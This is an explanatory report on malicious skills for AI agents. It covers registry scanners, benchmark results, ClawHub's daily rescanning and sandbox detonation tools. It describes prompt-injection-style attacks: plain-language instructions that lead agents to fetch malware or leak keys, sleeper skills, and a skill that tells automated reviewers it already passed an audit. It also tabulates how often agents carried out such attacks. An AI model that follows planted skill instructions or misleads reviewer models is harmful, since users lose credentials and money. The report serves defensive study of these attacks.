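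Read-only folders are inconvenient for agents that improve by writing their own skills, but such agents could write drafts in a separate folder for a person to review. VirusTotal similarly recommends making standing instructions unchangeable by default, monitoring them and reviewing edits like code. Not all memory can be protected this way, because memory is only useful if the agent can save notes to it.

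### Cleaning memory after an incident

ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* recommends inspecting memory files by hand after an incident. The user should keep a copy of the files as evidence. The search should cover saved notes, standing instructions, scheduled tasks and every skill the agent could edit, including skills from trustworthy authors. Comparing the hashes of installed skills with the lockfile will reveal changes. The search is worth doing even if the attack seems to have failed, because many of Qwen3.5-Plus's saved instructions worked only in the next session.

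A user who reads the files may spot an odd instruction but probably won't notice a wrong room number. It is safer to restore a copy of the memory from before the skill was installed. If there is no copy, the user can delete every entry made since then whose source they cannot confirm. Either way they will lose some useful notes, which the agent can learn again. The Decoder reports that Microsoft also advises people to review and delete saved memories regularly, which would leave them less to check after an incident.

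## Static scanners on test sets of malicious skills

Rejecting a malicious skill is easier than cleaning up after one, and registries rely mainly on static checks to catch them. In 2026, several research groups tested these checks by running scanners on collections of skills they knew to be malicious. The results varied widely, partly because of how scanners work and partly because of how the researchers built the collections. VirusTotal, for example, flagged none of the 91 malicious skills in one collection, but 99.3 per cent of the largest group of real-world skills in another.

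### One download instruction, three ways of reading it

Suppose minutes-helper includes an instruction for the agent to download a setup file from the author's website and run it before first use. An honest author might write this instruction, and the Paperclip attacker wrote a very similar one.

The simplest static check compares the text of each file with a list of patterns, such as a download command followed by a command that runs the downloaded file. Minutes-helper matches that pattern, but so does every harmless skill with the same line. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues gathered 115,209 rules for *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable ones, but they treat a match only as supporting evidence. Antivirus engines also look for patterns, mostly those of known malware. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), VirusTotal combines the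 verdicts of about seventy engines and services that rate web addresses. Minutes-helper's setup file isn't in the package, so VirusTotal can help only if somebody has already reported the file's address.

A scanner can also analyze code structure and data flow. It breaks a script into functions and commands, then follows each value from where it enters the program to where it leaves. If a script reads a login key, encodes it and sends it to a server, the scanner can connect the three steps, which is much stronger evidence that the script is malicious than finding them in unrelated places. If one of minutes-helper's scripts does the download, the scanner can confirm that the script runs the file it fetches. But if the download instruction is an English sentence in SKILL.md, the scanner has no code to trace.

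A language model can read the whole package and check whether the step fits the skill's purpose. A skill for tidying meeting notes shouldn't need to install a program from somebody's website, so a good model would probably flag it. But the same step would look reasonable in a skill for an app like Paperclip, which does need installing.

*MalSkillBench* compared twelve scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated for the benchmark, and 4,000 benign ones. The best configuration, which included a language model, caught 98.4 per cent of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the benign ones. Many benign skills, like malicious ones, install helpers, run commands or ask for access keys.

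None of these methods can determine what the setup file will contain when the agent downloads it.

### AgentTrap: 91 malicious tasks

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary requests, such as editing a slide deck, with skills that do harm along the way. Ten of its 91 malicious tasks used widely downloaded ClawHub skills. For the other 81, the researchers added payloads to popular benign skills. They based these on a scan of about 13,300 ClawHub skills and on expert analysis, then balanced the tasks across 16 kinds of harm, including some rare on the registry. They also made 50 benign tasks that required similar access.

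The best outside scanner, which combines text rules with a language model, flagged 50 of the 91 malicious packages and 4 of the 50 benign ones. The researchers' own scanner, GPT-5.4-mini with a prompt asking whether the package would lead to unsafe behaviour during an ordinary task, flagged 80 malicious packages and 2 benign ones. The question in the prompt evidently matters, but the researchers wrote both the prompt and the attacks, so their scanner would probably do worse on attacks designed by others.

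VirusTotal's score of zero should also be read cautiously. Zhuang and colleagues attribute it to attacks that work through a skill's instructions and leave no known malware signature. The researchers' safety precautions probably contributed too, because they replaced dangerous destinations with inert addresses and imitation services, which left little for a list of known threats to match.

They then had eight models use the skills in isolated workspaces. Some models ran both as a plain agent with a few basic tools and inside a full agent program. The table shows some of the results.

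| Model | Agent software | Attacks that succeeded, of 91 | Attacks the agent explicitly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain agent | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Plain agent | 27 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain agent | 17 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Plain agent | 75 | 5 |

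In the remaining runs, the agent never triggered the attack, left no evidence of one, or produced an inconclusive result. These runs account for much of the apparent difference between the two kinds of software. Claude Haiku had 56 inconclusive runs as a plain agent and only one in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet got further into the skills in Claude Code, so it both carried out and blocked more attacks there.

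As a reviewer, GPT-5.4-mini flagged 80 of the 91 packages. As a plain agent using the same skills, it explicitly blocked none of the attacks and carried out 43. A model can apparently recognise a malicious skill when asked about it, yet still follow that skill while working on a user's request. A separate review before the agent loads a skill is therefore worthwhile, even if the same model does both the review and the task.

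### SkillsMetric: five analyses and one score

For *SkillsMetric* (2026), Chen, Ji and colleagues built a scanner that uses no language model, which makes its blind spots easier to examine. It runs five analyses:

- Pattern density counts dangerous keywords and commands in relation to the length of the text.
- Statistical anomaly looks for unusual distributions of characters, which can reveal encoded or encrypted content.
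- Data flow follows sensitive data from its source to an exit such as a web request.
- Import anomaly looks for unusual combinations of software libraries.
- Capability mismatch compares what SKILL.md declares with what the code does.

If P, A, F, I and M are the results in that order, each from 0 to 100, the total score is

S = 0.15P + 0.20A + 0.30F + 0.15I + 0.10M + bonus.

The bonus is 5 points if two of the analyses other than statistical anomaly respond and 10 if three or more do. The scanner flags a skill at 25 points, so data flow is the only analysis that can flag a skill by itself. A suspicious download line that matches only the text patterns adds at most 15 points, so minutes-helper would pass unless another analysis also responded.

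Chen and colleagues tested the scanner on 2,000 benign skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they made by adding payloads to real skills. It caught 166 of the 266. The table shows nine of the sixteen attack types.

| What the malicious skill does | Detected |
|---|---|
| Sends private data out | 26 of 28 |
| Hides its payload inside other content | 26 of 28 |
| Contains a dangerous command in plain text | 24 of 29 |
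| Installs a lasting backdoor | 7 of 11 |
| Manipulates the agent with plain-language instructions | 5 of 12 |
| Fetches a script from elsewhere | 8 of 29 |
| Alters the machine's settings | 2 of 9 |
| Destroys files or damages their permissions | 0 of 11 |
| Uses a compromised dependency | 2 of 2 |

The low score for fetched scripts matters most for sleeper skills. The score of zero occurs because legitimate clean-up scripts delete files with the same commands as malicious skills, so a rule against those commands would flag many harmless skills.

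Several samples are too small to give precise rates. A scanner that catches only one in four compromised dependencies would still catch both in a sample of two about 6 per cent of the time. The result for plain-language attacks, 5 out of 12, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 72 per cent. Chen and colleagues didn't test time bombs as a separate category, so the results provide little information about payloads that wait for a date.

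The scanner's precision is also uncertain. It was 63.4 per cent in a single run at the 25-point threshold, but 89.4 per cent in cross-validation, which repeats the test on different portions of the data. The paper's headline score uses the higher figure. When the researchers scanned the SKILL.md files of 138,133 public skills, most of the top-scoring skills they inspected were legitimate security tools.

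### Reading only the parts that hold a model's attention

A language model gives some parts of a text more weight than others, which researchers call attention. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) reason that an instruction must attract a model's attention before the model can follow it. Their detector divides a skill into pieces, such as paragraphs and code blocks, and a very small model reads them all. The detector then sends the five pieces that received the most attention to a larger model, which judges whether any are malicious.

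In a laboratory test, it caught 11 of 21 malicious skills without a false alarm. The five selected pieces included the planted instruction in 86 per cent of the malicious skills, so the larger model often failed to flag a skill even when it had received that instruction.

Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. For comparison, they had the larger model read every skill in full. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. The table shows how many of the 131 each method found.

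| Threat class | Confirmed skills | Attention-based detector | Same model reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious | 49 | 41 (84%) | 44 (90%) |
| Disguised as something useful | 82 | 68 (83%) | 37 (45%) |

The larger model did worse on disguised skills when it had more to read, probably because a lot of harmless documentation surrounded the harmful part. These percentages cover only skills that at least one of the two methods flagged, so they are not true recall, which would also count the skills that both methods missed.

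The precision of 83 per cent is also a favourable estimate, because it leaves out 121 skills on which the reviewers could not agree and 80 tools for security testing and attack research. If all 121 disputed skills were benign, precision would fall to 47 per cent. Researchers found in 2026 that disguised malicious skills passed the scanners they tested.

### How the test set changes the score

VirusTotal caught 21.6 per cent of all the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, but 87.9 per cent of the 703 that came from real attacks. Most of those 703 contain fake prerequisites, which are the kind of evidence antivirus engines look for. A scanner that does well against recent attacks can therefore do badly against an attacker who tries something else. VirusTotal wrongly flagged only 4 of the 4,000 benign skills, but this test was easy because those skills had all passed ClawHub's screening, which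 uses VirusTotal.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined public sources into *MaliciousSkillBench*, a collection of 9,740 distinct skills that is separate from the similarly named one. They trained simple detectors on the words in each skill's main instructions. The strongest detector wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of benign skills when the training and test skills came from the same mixture of sources. On skills from three sources left out of training, it still caught 802 of 839 malicious skills but wrongly flagged 340 of 545 benign ones (62 per cent). It had probably learned features specific to particular collections as well as signs of an attack.

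Existing scanners had the opposite problem. SkillSpector flagged under 1 per cent of the benign skills from those three sources but none of the malicious ones. Wang and colleagues had switched off SkillSpector's language model and given each scanner only the main instruction text, so the test is weak evidence of how well the full product works. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5 per cent of the malicious skills in this test but 91 per cent in the one by Truong-Le and colleagues, which used different skills and settings.

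### Three reasons a harmful skill can pass

The harmful content is sometimes absent at review, as it was with postmark-mcp, the first Paperclip look-alikes and AIR's linked page. These test sets hardly measure how scanners handle such cases, because researchers can label a skill malicious only if it already contains an attack or a step that fetches one. A high score is therefore no evidence that a scanner would catch a sleeper skill before it changes.

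In other cases the content is present but its purpose depends on context. A command that deletes a folder may be a clean-up or sabotage, depending on what the user asked for and what is in the folder. Even the people who label test skills disagree. Wang and colleagues found 34 skills with essentially identical text that some sources had labelled malicious and others benign, and excluded them from the benchmark. A scanner can do better on such cases if it has more information, such as who published the skill, what the surrounding project does and who owns an address.

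Reading a skill's files also can't always show whether its payload will run. The files of a skill such as Stealth Ops show the trigger conditions, but not whether a user's machine will ever meet them. If a payload waits for a reply from an outside server, nothing in the files shows whether that reply will come. A reader can still object to the payload itself, so not knowing whether it will run mainly prevents a reliable verdict of "safe".

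### Why no scanner can be right about every program

Even if a program depends on nothing outside itself, a reader may be unable to tell whether its trigger will ever fire. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. To certify the program as safe, someone would have to prove that no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which most mathematicians believe but nobody has proved.

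Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of the result, running forever if the result was "stops" and stopping if it was "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program whichever result it gave.

A perfect harm detector would have to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops. Any program can be placed inside a larger one that runs it without letting it affect the outside world, then does something harmful if it stops. The larger program does harm if and only if the original stops, so a perfect harm detector could always determine whether the original stops. *Metamorphism* (2026) recounts how Fred Cohen used the same kind of argument to show that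 no procedure can identify every computer virus.

Running a program for long enough under the right conditions will reveal any violation of a simple prohibition, but no amount of uneventful running can prove, for every program, that no violation will happen later. Whether a program will violate the prohibition within a fixed period can be determined, but Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker would need almost the full period for some programs.

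Scanners are still useful because they don't have to be right about every program. A registry can reject a skill it cannot clear, or send it to a person for review. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) makes a similar case for tools that look for programming errors, where approximate answers are often good enough. Approximation leads to false alarms, missed problems, or both. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) warns that too many false alarms can hide a real flaw. A registry could also enforce some rules perfectly, such as a ban on scripts, because anyone can see whether a folder contains one, but that ban would exclude many useful skills.

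In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were atypical, but an attacker can construct one deliberately. Most of the failures in the scanner tests had simpler causes, though. The 11 destructive skills that *SkillsMetric* missed used ordinary commands, and the scanner had no information about what the user wanted.

### What static checks do well

Static checks are fast enough to run on every skill. *SkillsMetric* processed 142 skills a second, so its scan of 138,133 SKILL.md files would take about 16 minutes. The survey by Liu and colleagues, which ran far fewer skills in containers, took three days. Static checks also read code that may never run in a sandbox.

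Static scanners work best on kinds of threat that are already known. VirusTotal caught 99.3 per cent of the real malware-delivery skills in *MalSkillBench*. In *SkillAudit* (2026), a static scanner found 90.9 per cent of 186 problems that people had planted in 29 skills, and 97 per cent of the most serious ones, though it also reported problems that weren't there.

Chen and colleagues suggest running a fast scanner first and sending a language model only the roughly 2 per cent of skills that the scanner flags as doubtful. They estimate that this would cut the cost of model review about fiftyfold. But the model would not review the skills the scanner clears, which at the 25-point threshold would have included 100 of the 266 malicious test skills.

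Etteib and colleagues estimate that their attention-based scan of 134,934 skills cost $34 in fees for the larger model, compared with about $76 for having that model read every skill in full. The saving may not be worth it, since at those prices a registry can afford to have a model read every new skill. Checking the results would cost more. If a registry received 500 benign skills a day and used the scanner with the highest recall in *MalSkillBench*, its staff would have more than 100 false alarms to read daily at that scanner's false-positive rate.

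## ClawHub: scanning at publication and again every day

Benchmarks usually scan each skill once, but a registry can scan a skill again after publishing it. In February 2026, OpenClaw promised daily rescans on ClawHub, shortly after Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on the registry and judged 341 malicious. A daily scan can shorten the time a harmful skill stays available, but only if something relevant has changed since the previous scan.

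### The pipeline of February 2026

On February 2, VirusTotal announced that Code Insight, its service that uses a language model to describe files, could now read OpenClaw skills. Soon after, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would send every published skill to VirusTotal.

ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive with a file that records the publisher and version history. ZIP archives normally contain timestamps, which could give the same files a different hash each time they are packed, so ClawHub keeps the timestamps and compression consistent. It then computes a SHA-256 hash of the whole archive and looks it up in VirusTotal's database.

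If VirusTotal already has a Code Insight verdict for that exact archive, ClawHub gets it immediately. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive for a new scan. Since the archive includes the publisher's details, a copy of a known malicious skill published under another account should have a different hash and get a new scan.

Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini model, reads SKILL.md first, then the scripts and other files it refers to. It reports whether the skill downloads and runs outside code, reads sensitive data, uses the network or contains instructions that could lead the agent to behave unsafely. Based on the verdict, ClawHub approves a benign skill automatically, puts a warning on a suspicious one but leaves it available, or blocks downloads of a malicious one. ClawHub also re-scans all active skills every day to catch any that have turned malicious.

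As OpenClaw describes it, Code Insight is a static check that reads the package without running it. OpenClaw lists it under "behavioral analysis", presumably because it assesses what the code would do instead of matching it against known malware. A user who saw that label could easily assume that the scan runs the skill. VirusTotal has sandboxes that run suspicious files, but OpenClaw does not include them in the steps for ClawHub.

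OpenClaw was otherwise frank about the scan's limits. It called the scan "not a silver bullet", a warning that The Hacker News repeated, and told users that a clean result does not make a skill safe. It also noted that a harmful instruction in plain language won't match a virus signature. This limits antivirus engines more than Code Insight, which can read such instructions.

### What ClawHub checks now

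ClawHub's audit has changed considerably since February. In September, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed four parts: SkillSpector, a Tencent scanner called A.I.G, VirusTotal, and a risk analysis by ClawHub's own system, ClawScan. By then, OpenClaw treated VirusTotal as "telemetry", evidence about known malware that did not replace ClawHub's own judgement. In the late-November version of the page, OpenClaw no longer mentions VirusTotal as part of the audit or as evidence for ClawScan.

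Neither version mentions a re-scan interval or whether the daily scans continue. The only source for "every day" is therefore the February announcement, which described a pipeline built around a scanner that the current audit page no longer lists.

According to the documentation, an owner who believes that ClawHub wrongly held or flagged a skill can request a re-scan. OpenClaw limits the number of requests and scans only the latest version, so a re-scan would not produce a new verdict for someone who has pinned an older one. The procedure is a form of appeal, so the owner of a malicious skill with a clean result has no reason to use it. Users can report a skill, and ClawHub automatically hides it once more than three people have done so.

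For skills.sh, the evidence about timing is indirect. The twelve-week-old audit of a genuine Paperclip skill suggests that re-scans there are far from daily.

### What ClawScan adds

ClawScan checks whether a skill's contents and the access it requests fit its stated purpose. A skill that publishes blog posts needs access to the user's blog account, so ClawScan shouldn't treat that access as a sign of malice.

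The audit page shows two results. The risk level, from low to high, describes how much power the skill would have in normal use. The audit status indicates how to proceed: "Pass" means no visible issue above low risk, "Review" means the user should read the findings first, "Warn" means extra care is needed, and "Malicious" means the skill should not be installed. Other labels mark unfinished or failed audits. The blog skill might get "Review" with medium risk, which would not imply wrongdoing. Two results are more useful than a single score because a powerful, legitimate skill calls for a different response than a weak, deceptive one.

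OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) describes the version of the software published in June as a framework that runs several scanners, keeps their raw findings and can pass them to a language model to judge. Outsiders can therefore test whether a new prompt or scanner improves the results. On ClawHub, A.I.G supplies evidence but cannot block a skill by itself.

ClawScan also uses the publisher's own explanations, including optional notes about unusual behaviour. These explanations can prevent false alarms, but an attacker can also write a reassuring note. In October, VirusTotal described a malicious skill that contained a message to automated reviewers claiming that the skill had already passed an audit. A scanner should check such a claim, and perhaps treat it as a reason for suspicion.

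ClawHub deals well with one gap in its scanning. The current version of A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python files, which store code in a form meant for machines rather than people. Until Tencent fixes this, ClawHub rejects any skill that includes them. A few honest authors may have to repackage their work, but a skill cannot get a clean result because A.I.G was unable to read these files.

### What a second scan can find

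The date of a ClawHub scan matters because a later scan could reach a different verdict if the files, the available information about malware, or the model had changed. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) shows that the model gpt-5-mini rated version 0.2.4 of one skill "benign" with high confidence on March 3.

| What has changed since the last scan | What a re-scan can find |
|---|---|
| The skill's files | A new payload, if the scanner fetches the current files |
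| Information about known malware | An old file or address that somebody has since reported, if the scanner checks again |
| The scanner's rules or model | A payload that the earlier scanner misjudged, if the new one reads the files |
| A page the skill links to | Nothing, unless the scanner opens the page |
| Nothing | Nothing with fixed rules; a language model may occasionally answer differently |

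OpenClaw said the daily scan was meant to catch clean skills that turn malicious. But ClawHub scans every new version anyway, so changed files are the least important reason for the daily scan there. Scanning old versions again is useful mainly because somebody may have learned something new about them. Re-scans matter much more on an index such as skills.sh, where files can change without an upload.

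The lookup step could cancel most of the benefit of daily scanning. If the daily scan follows the same steps as the first, ClawHub would compute the hash of an unchanged skill and retrieve the existing Code Insight verdict. Gemini would not analyze the skill again, even if Google had improved the model since. OpenClaw does not say whether the daily scan skips the lookup. The scan would have to request a new analysis, at least whenever the model or the rules change, to be of much use.

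Cost is no longer a good reason to rely on stored verdicts. At the prices Etteib and colleagues report, having a language model reread 10,700 skills, roughly the number on ClawHub in mid-February, would cost about $6.

### How long a harmful skill stays up

Suppose a registry scans every skill at a fixed interval T, and each scan has a chance d of detecting a harmful skill, independently of earlier scans. If the skill turns harmful at a random moment, the next scan comes after T/2 on average. Detection takes 1/d scans on average, so there are 1/d − 1 further intervals after that first scan. The mean wait is

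T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

With daily scans and d = 0.5, that gives 1.5 days.

| Chance of detection per scan | Mean wait, daily scans | Mean wait, weekly scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 days | 3.5 days |
| 0.9 | 0.6 days | 4.3 days |
| 0.5 | 1.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 0.1 | 9.5 days | 66.5 days |

A popular skill can still spread in a day and a half. On July 11, the leading Paperclip look-alike had 7,800 installs in 24 hours, so at that rate it would have gained another 11,700 before detection. Detection within 1.5 days would still be much faster than on skills.sh, where the altered Paperclip skills stayed up for three weeks.

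The formula is too optimistic because scans of the same files are not independent. Suppose a scanner always recognises half of all malicious skills and never recognises the other half. Its first scan catches 50 per cent, as in the example. Independent scans would catch more than 99 per cent after a week of daily scanning, but this scanner would still have caught only 50 per cent, and the mean wait for all malicious skills would be infinite.

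A real scanner is somewhere between these extremes, but one case from ClawHub is close to the bad one. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, examined a malicious skill that the security firm JFrog had publicly disclosed in March 2026. In mid-May the skill was still available for download, with a clean verdict from VirusTotal. Even if JFrog disclosed it on the last day of March, daily scans would have checked it about 45 times by May 15. If each scan had an independent 0.5 chance of detecting it, the probability that all 45 missed it would be about one in 35 trillion. With a chance of only 0.1 per scan, the probability would still be less than 1 per cent.

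So either the scans kept making the same mistake, or ClawHub was not reanalysing the skill each day. The skill contained a file large enough that many scanners would skip it, which supports the first explanation. Repeating the scan doesn't help if the scanner skips the same file every time. A registry can solve this the way ClawHub handles compiled Python, by refusing to pass any skill that its scanners have not scanned completely.

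Full independence between daily scans would also have a drawback, because false alarms would be independent too. If each scan had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of flagging a harmless skill, about 31 per cent of harmless skills would be flagged at least once in a year. A registry gains more by adding a scanner with different weaknesses than by running the same one more often. ClawScan partly does this by using several scanners, although its final judgement can still miss what they found.

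### Counting malicious skills

Koi updated its February audit on the 16th, by which time ClawHub had grown from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700. Koi's count of malicious skills had risen from 341 to 824. Other companies have published totals, but they counted different things.

| Source | Date | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | Early February 2026 | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
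| Koi, update | February 16, 2026 | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Snyk | Early 2026 | 3,984 from major marketplaces | 76 | 1.9% |
| VirusTotal | October 2026 | 35,878 submitted to VirusTotal | 6,637 | 18.5% |

Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share of the registry fell by about a third because the registry grew faster. If all 483 additional malicious skills were among the roughly 7,800 skills added to the registry, about 6 per cent of those added were malicious. The fall in share is not good evidence that ClawHub's new scanning worked, because Koi published its update so soon after the announcement and did not report how many of the 824 skills ClawHub had already blocked or removed.

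The first audit also gives little indication of how many attackers there were, because Koi attributes 335 of the 341 skills to what appears to be a single campaign. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov carried out the audit with an OpenClaw agent and checked every finding.

Snyk examined skills from ClawHub and other marketplaces and found at least one critical security problem in 13.4 per cent of them, seven times the share with a confirmed malicious payload. Careless authors were apparently much more common than proven attackers. Several of the malicious skills were still available when Snyk published its findings.

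VirusTotal's figures come from its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). The high share does not mean that almost a fifth of public skills are malicious, because people often send files to VirusTotal when they suspect them, and the verdicts appear to come from its own automated analysis. Liu and colleagues confirmed only 0.16 per cent of the skills in their survey as malicious.

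About 62 per cent of the malicious skills, or some 4,100, contained no malicious code. Their payload was in the plain-language instructions. Only 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4 per cent, hid the instruction from a person viewing the file in an ordinary browser or editor, though VirusTotal considers this a minimum. In most of the others, a careful reader could have seen the harmful text, even if its author had made it look routine.

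These numbers support using a language model in the pipeline. OpenClaw's February caveat about plain-language attacks does not apply to every such attack, since VirusTotal's analysis flagged thousands of them. It is unclear how many the analysis missed, because VirusTotal reports only the attacks it found.

### Five skills that ClawHub did not block

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 looked for harmful skills that got past VirusTotal and ClawScan, then ClawHub's main defences. It reported five that ClawHub had not blocked, and OpenClaw then deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings don't give a miss rate.

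Two of the skills, published on May 17, posed as assistants for financial traders and led Mac users to malware that steals credentials. ClawHub's audit gave one of them a "Pass" and had no verdict on the other. Both used the same kind of fake setup step as more than 300 skills from the February campaign, but with a new server and a different malicious program. A scanner that recognised the method should have flagged them, although a list of known files and addresses would not have. Missing them was a worse failure than missing a new kind of attack, because researchers had publicly described the method three months earlier.

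The skill with the oversized file contained the address of the February campaign's original server, which was still active. That address was already known to be malicious, so a re-scan with updated information should find it. Unit 42's account is inconsistent about ClawScan's result, with the audit in review according to the text but passed in the screenshot. Both show a clean VirusTotal verdict.

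Another skill offered advice on banks and brokers. On each use, it fetched a list of about 60 financial products from its publisher's site and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list without publishing a new version of the skill, so a daily scan of the package would have missed the change, as with AIR's documentation link. The commission scheme was visible in SKILL.md from the start, so a reviewer could have objected to it without knowing what the list would later contain.

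The fifth skill had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for a token launch. The publisher could buy the token cheaply before the agents received any, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. The scheme needed no stolen password or malicious program, so a scanner would have to identify the financial arrangement itself as fraud, which is hard for a check designed mainly to protect the user's machine.

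Palo Alto Networks sells products for this problem, including one from Koi, so it has an interest in showing that the registry's checks are insufficient. But OpenClaw deleted all five skills, which suggests that it accepted the findings. On June 1, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA to run another scanner on its skills.

### Audits that run only at certain moments

Some registries rescan a skill only when a particular event occurs. The cloud security company Orca Security tested a prominent, unnamed marketplace whose installer usually fetches skills from GitHub. The marketplace scanned each skill when it was first listed and again when it passed a certain level of popularity. Orca published a harmless skill, waited for the first scan and then changed the files. The listing still showed the original clean result while new users received the altered version.

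Scanning popular skills again is a reasonable way to save effort because they can harm the most people, but popularity is a poor signal that a skill's files have changed. A skill can change when it has ten users and reach the threshold weeks later, or change just after the second scan. Orca also found that the marketplace accepted install reports without verifying them, so the install count might not measure real popularity. The marketplace flagged Orca's skill only after it had run on strangers' machines and sent their network addresses and machine names to Orca. As with AIR's experiment, the people who installed the skill had not agreed to take part in a test.

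A clean label can also stay on a skill that is already malicious. In November 2026, the Dutch news report *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* (ID.nl) described a campaign in which attackers copied well-known skills and added Windows malware. AIR counted 487 infected public repositories on November 26, including some that held other kinds of software. One infected skill was still in a public directory with a "PASS" from three automated checkers. The report does not give the scan dates, so the labels may have been out of date or all three checkers may have missed the malware.

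Orca recommends continuous scanning. For an index, it would be most useful to scan a skill whenever its repository changes, since comparing two hashes takes much less computation than analysing every skill each day. The listing could show which version the auditors had read, and the installer could show their verdict only for that version. Users would then see "not yet audited" instead of an old "Pass" until the new version was audited. This would have exposed the change in Orca's test before a scanner had analysed the new files.

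Unchanged skills need a different scanning schedule. When somebody reports a malicious address, the registry can search all its stored files for it the same day, which would also have helped with the oversized file on ClawHub. When the registry adopts a better model, it can use it to rescan all the files. It would also have to regularly check any outside pages that skills depend on.

When the registry issues a new verdict on a skill, people who already installed it also need to be told, because blocking downloads leaves their copies in place. Koi's Clawdex tool checks installed skills against Koi's list of malicious ones, so it can warn users about a skill that looked clean when they installed it, though only if Koi has since flagged it. Clawdex is itself a skill on ClawHub, and anyone looking for it should check the publisher, because the malicious skills in Koi's February update include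 fake security scanners.

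## SkillDetonate and a hybrid pipeline: judging skills by running them

Zenity Labs found the Paperclip look-alikes by running skills in bulk. Two research systems from 2026 automate that approach. SkillDetonate, which *Cloak and Detonate* introduced in July, has an agent use a skill in a sandbox and bases its verdict only on what happens there. In November, Truong-Le and colleagues described a pipeline that combines a sandbox run with a static check and a language model's judgement. In tests, both systems caught most malicious skills and raised few false alarms. On a registry, however, most of their alarms would still be false, and neither can detect harm that has not arrived yet.

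### Following a stolen key through the sandbox

A harmful version of minutes-helper might include a script that reads a login key, encodes it and sends it to a stranger's server. To test such a skill, SkillDetonate puts it in a container with an ordinary agent, the open-source program OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. It records the operations that programs request from the operating system, such as opening a file, starting another program or contacting a server. It does not ask the agent whether the skill is malicious.

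A layer of software between the sandbox and its files handles every request to open a file. The skill's own files open normally. When the script tries to open the login key, it gets a unique marker instead of a real key. When it tries to open any other file outside the skill, the layer reports that no such file exists.

SkillDetonate then follows the marked data along three routes:

- Between files and programs, it marks everything that a program writes after reading marked data. Encoding or encrypting the key does not remove the mark, because SkillDetonate tracks which program read which file, not what the contents look like.
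- Inside a single program, it follows the value itself, which covers a script that encodes the key and sends it straight away.
- In the agent's context, the model sees only the marker. If the marker turns up in something the agent writes later, the data must have come from the sensitive file.

Two rules turn these records into a verdict. The confidentiality rule forbids sending marked data to any outside address not on a trusted list, so it catches the theft of the key. The integrity rule allows writing only to listed folders once the agent has read the skill, and it forbids installing or running programs from untrusted sources. This rule should also catch a skill that adds lines to the agent's standing instructions, as the devinism installer did, if the tester keeps those instruction files off the list.

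Some skills write new instructions for the agent during the run. SkillDetonate watches for new instruction files in the skill's folder and gives them to the agent in the same session. When the researchers switched this step off, detection of skills that unpack their instructions fell from 95 to 30 per cent. Switching off the markers hardly changed detection but raised the false-positive rate from 2 to 16 per cent, because SkillDetonate could no longer distinguish a skill that reads a private file and uses the network from one that sends the file over the network.

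### Results on made-up and real attacks

The researchers first used SkillJect, a benchmark of 150 malicious skills with planted instructions. They also tested two disguised versions of each skill. The headline figures of 97 per cent detection and 2 per cent false positives are averages over all three versions. For comparison, they ran Cisco's scanner and prompted the same OpenCode agent to assess each skill.

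| Test | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Agent's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attacks caught, original skills | 98% | 64% | 55% |
| Benchmark attacks caught, all three versions | 97% | 31% | 62% |
| Real attacks caught, original skills | 88% | 99% | 84% |
| Real attacks caught, all three versions | 87% | 39% | 73% |
| Benign skills flagged, original skills | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Benign skills flagged, all three versions | 2% | 11% | 14% |

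Cisco's scanner beat SkillDetonate by 11 percentage points on undisguised real malicious skills. Most of those skills contain a fake setup step, which a scanner can find by reading. The argument for running skills is that an attacker can rewrite that step to evade a scanner, but the skill still has to carry out the theft in some form.

The 87 per cent is also a favourable figure. The real skills came from *MalSkillBench*, and the researchers kept only the 622 of its 703 whose attack they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. Leaving out skills that the system cannot run is more likely to raise the score than lower it, although the researchers argue that it makes their result a lower bound. If the other 81 counted as misses, the system would have caught about 78 per cent of the original skills. The sample is also repetitive, since two accounts wrote 569 of the 703. In *Demystifying Detectors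 Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates and were left with 193 distinct skills, 148 of which they judged malicious.

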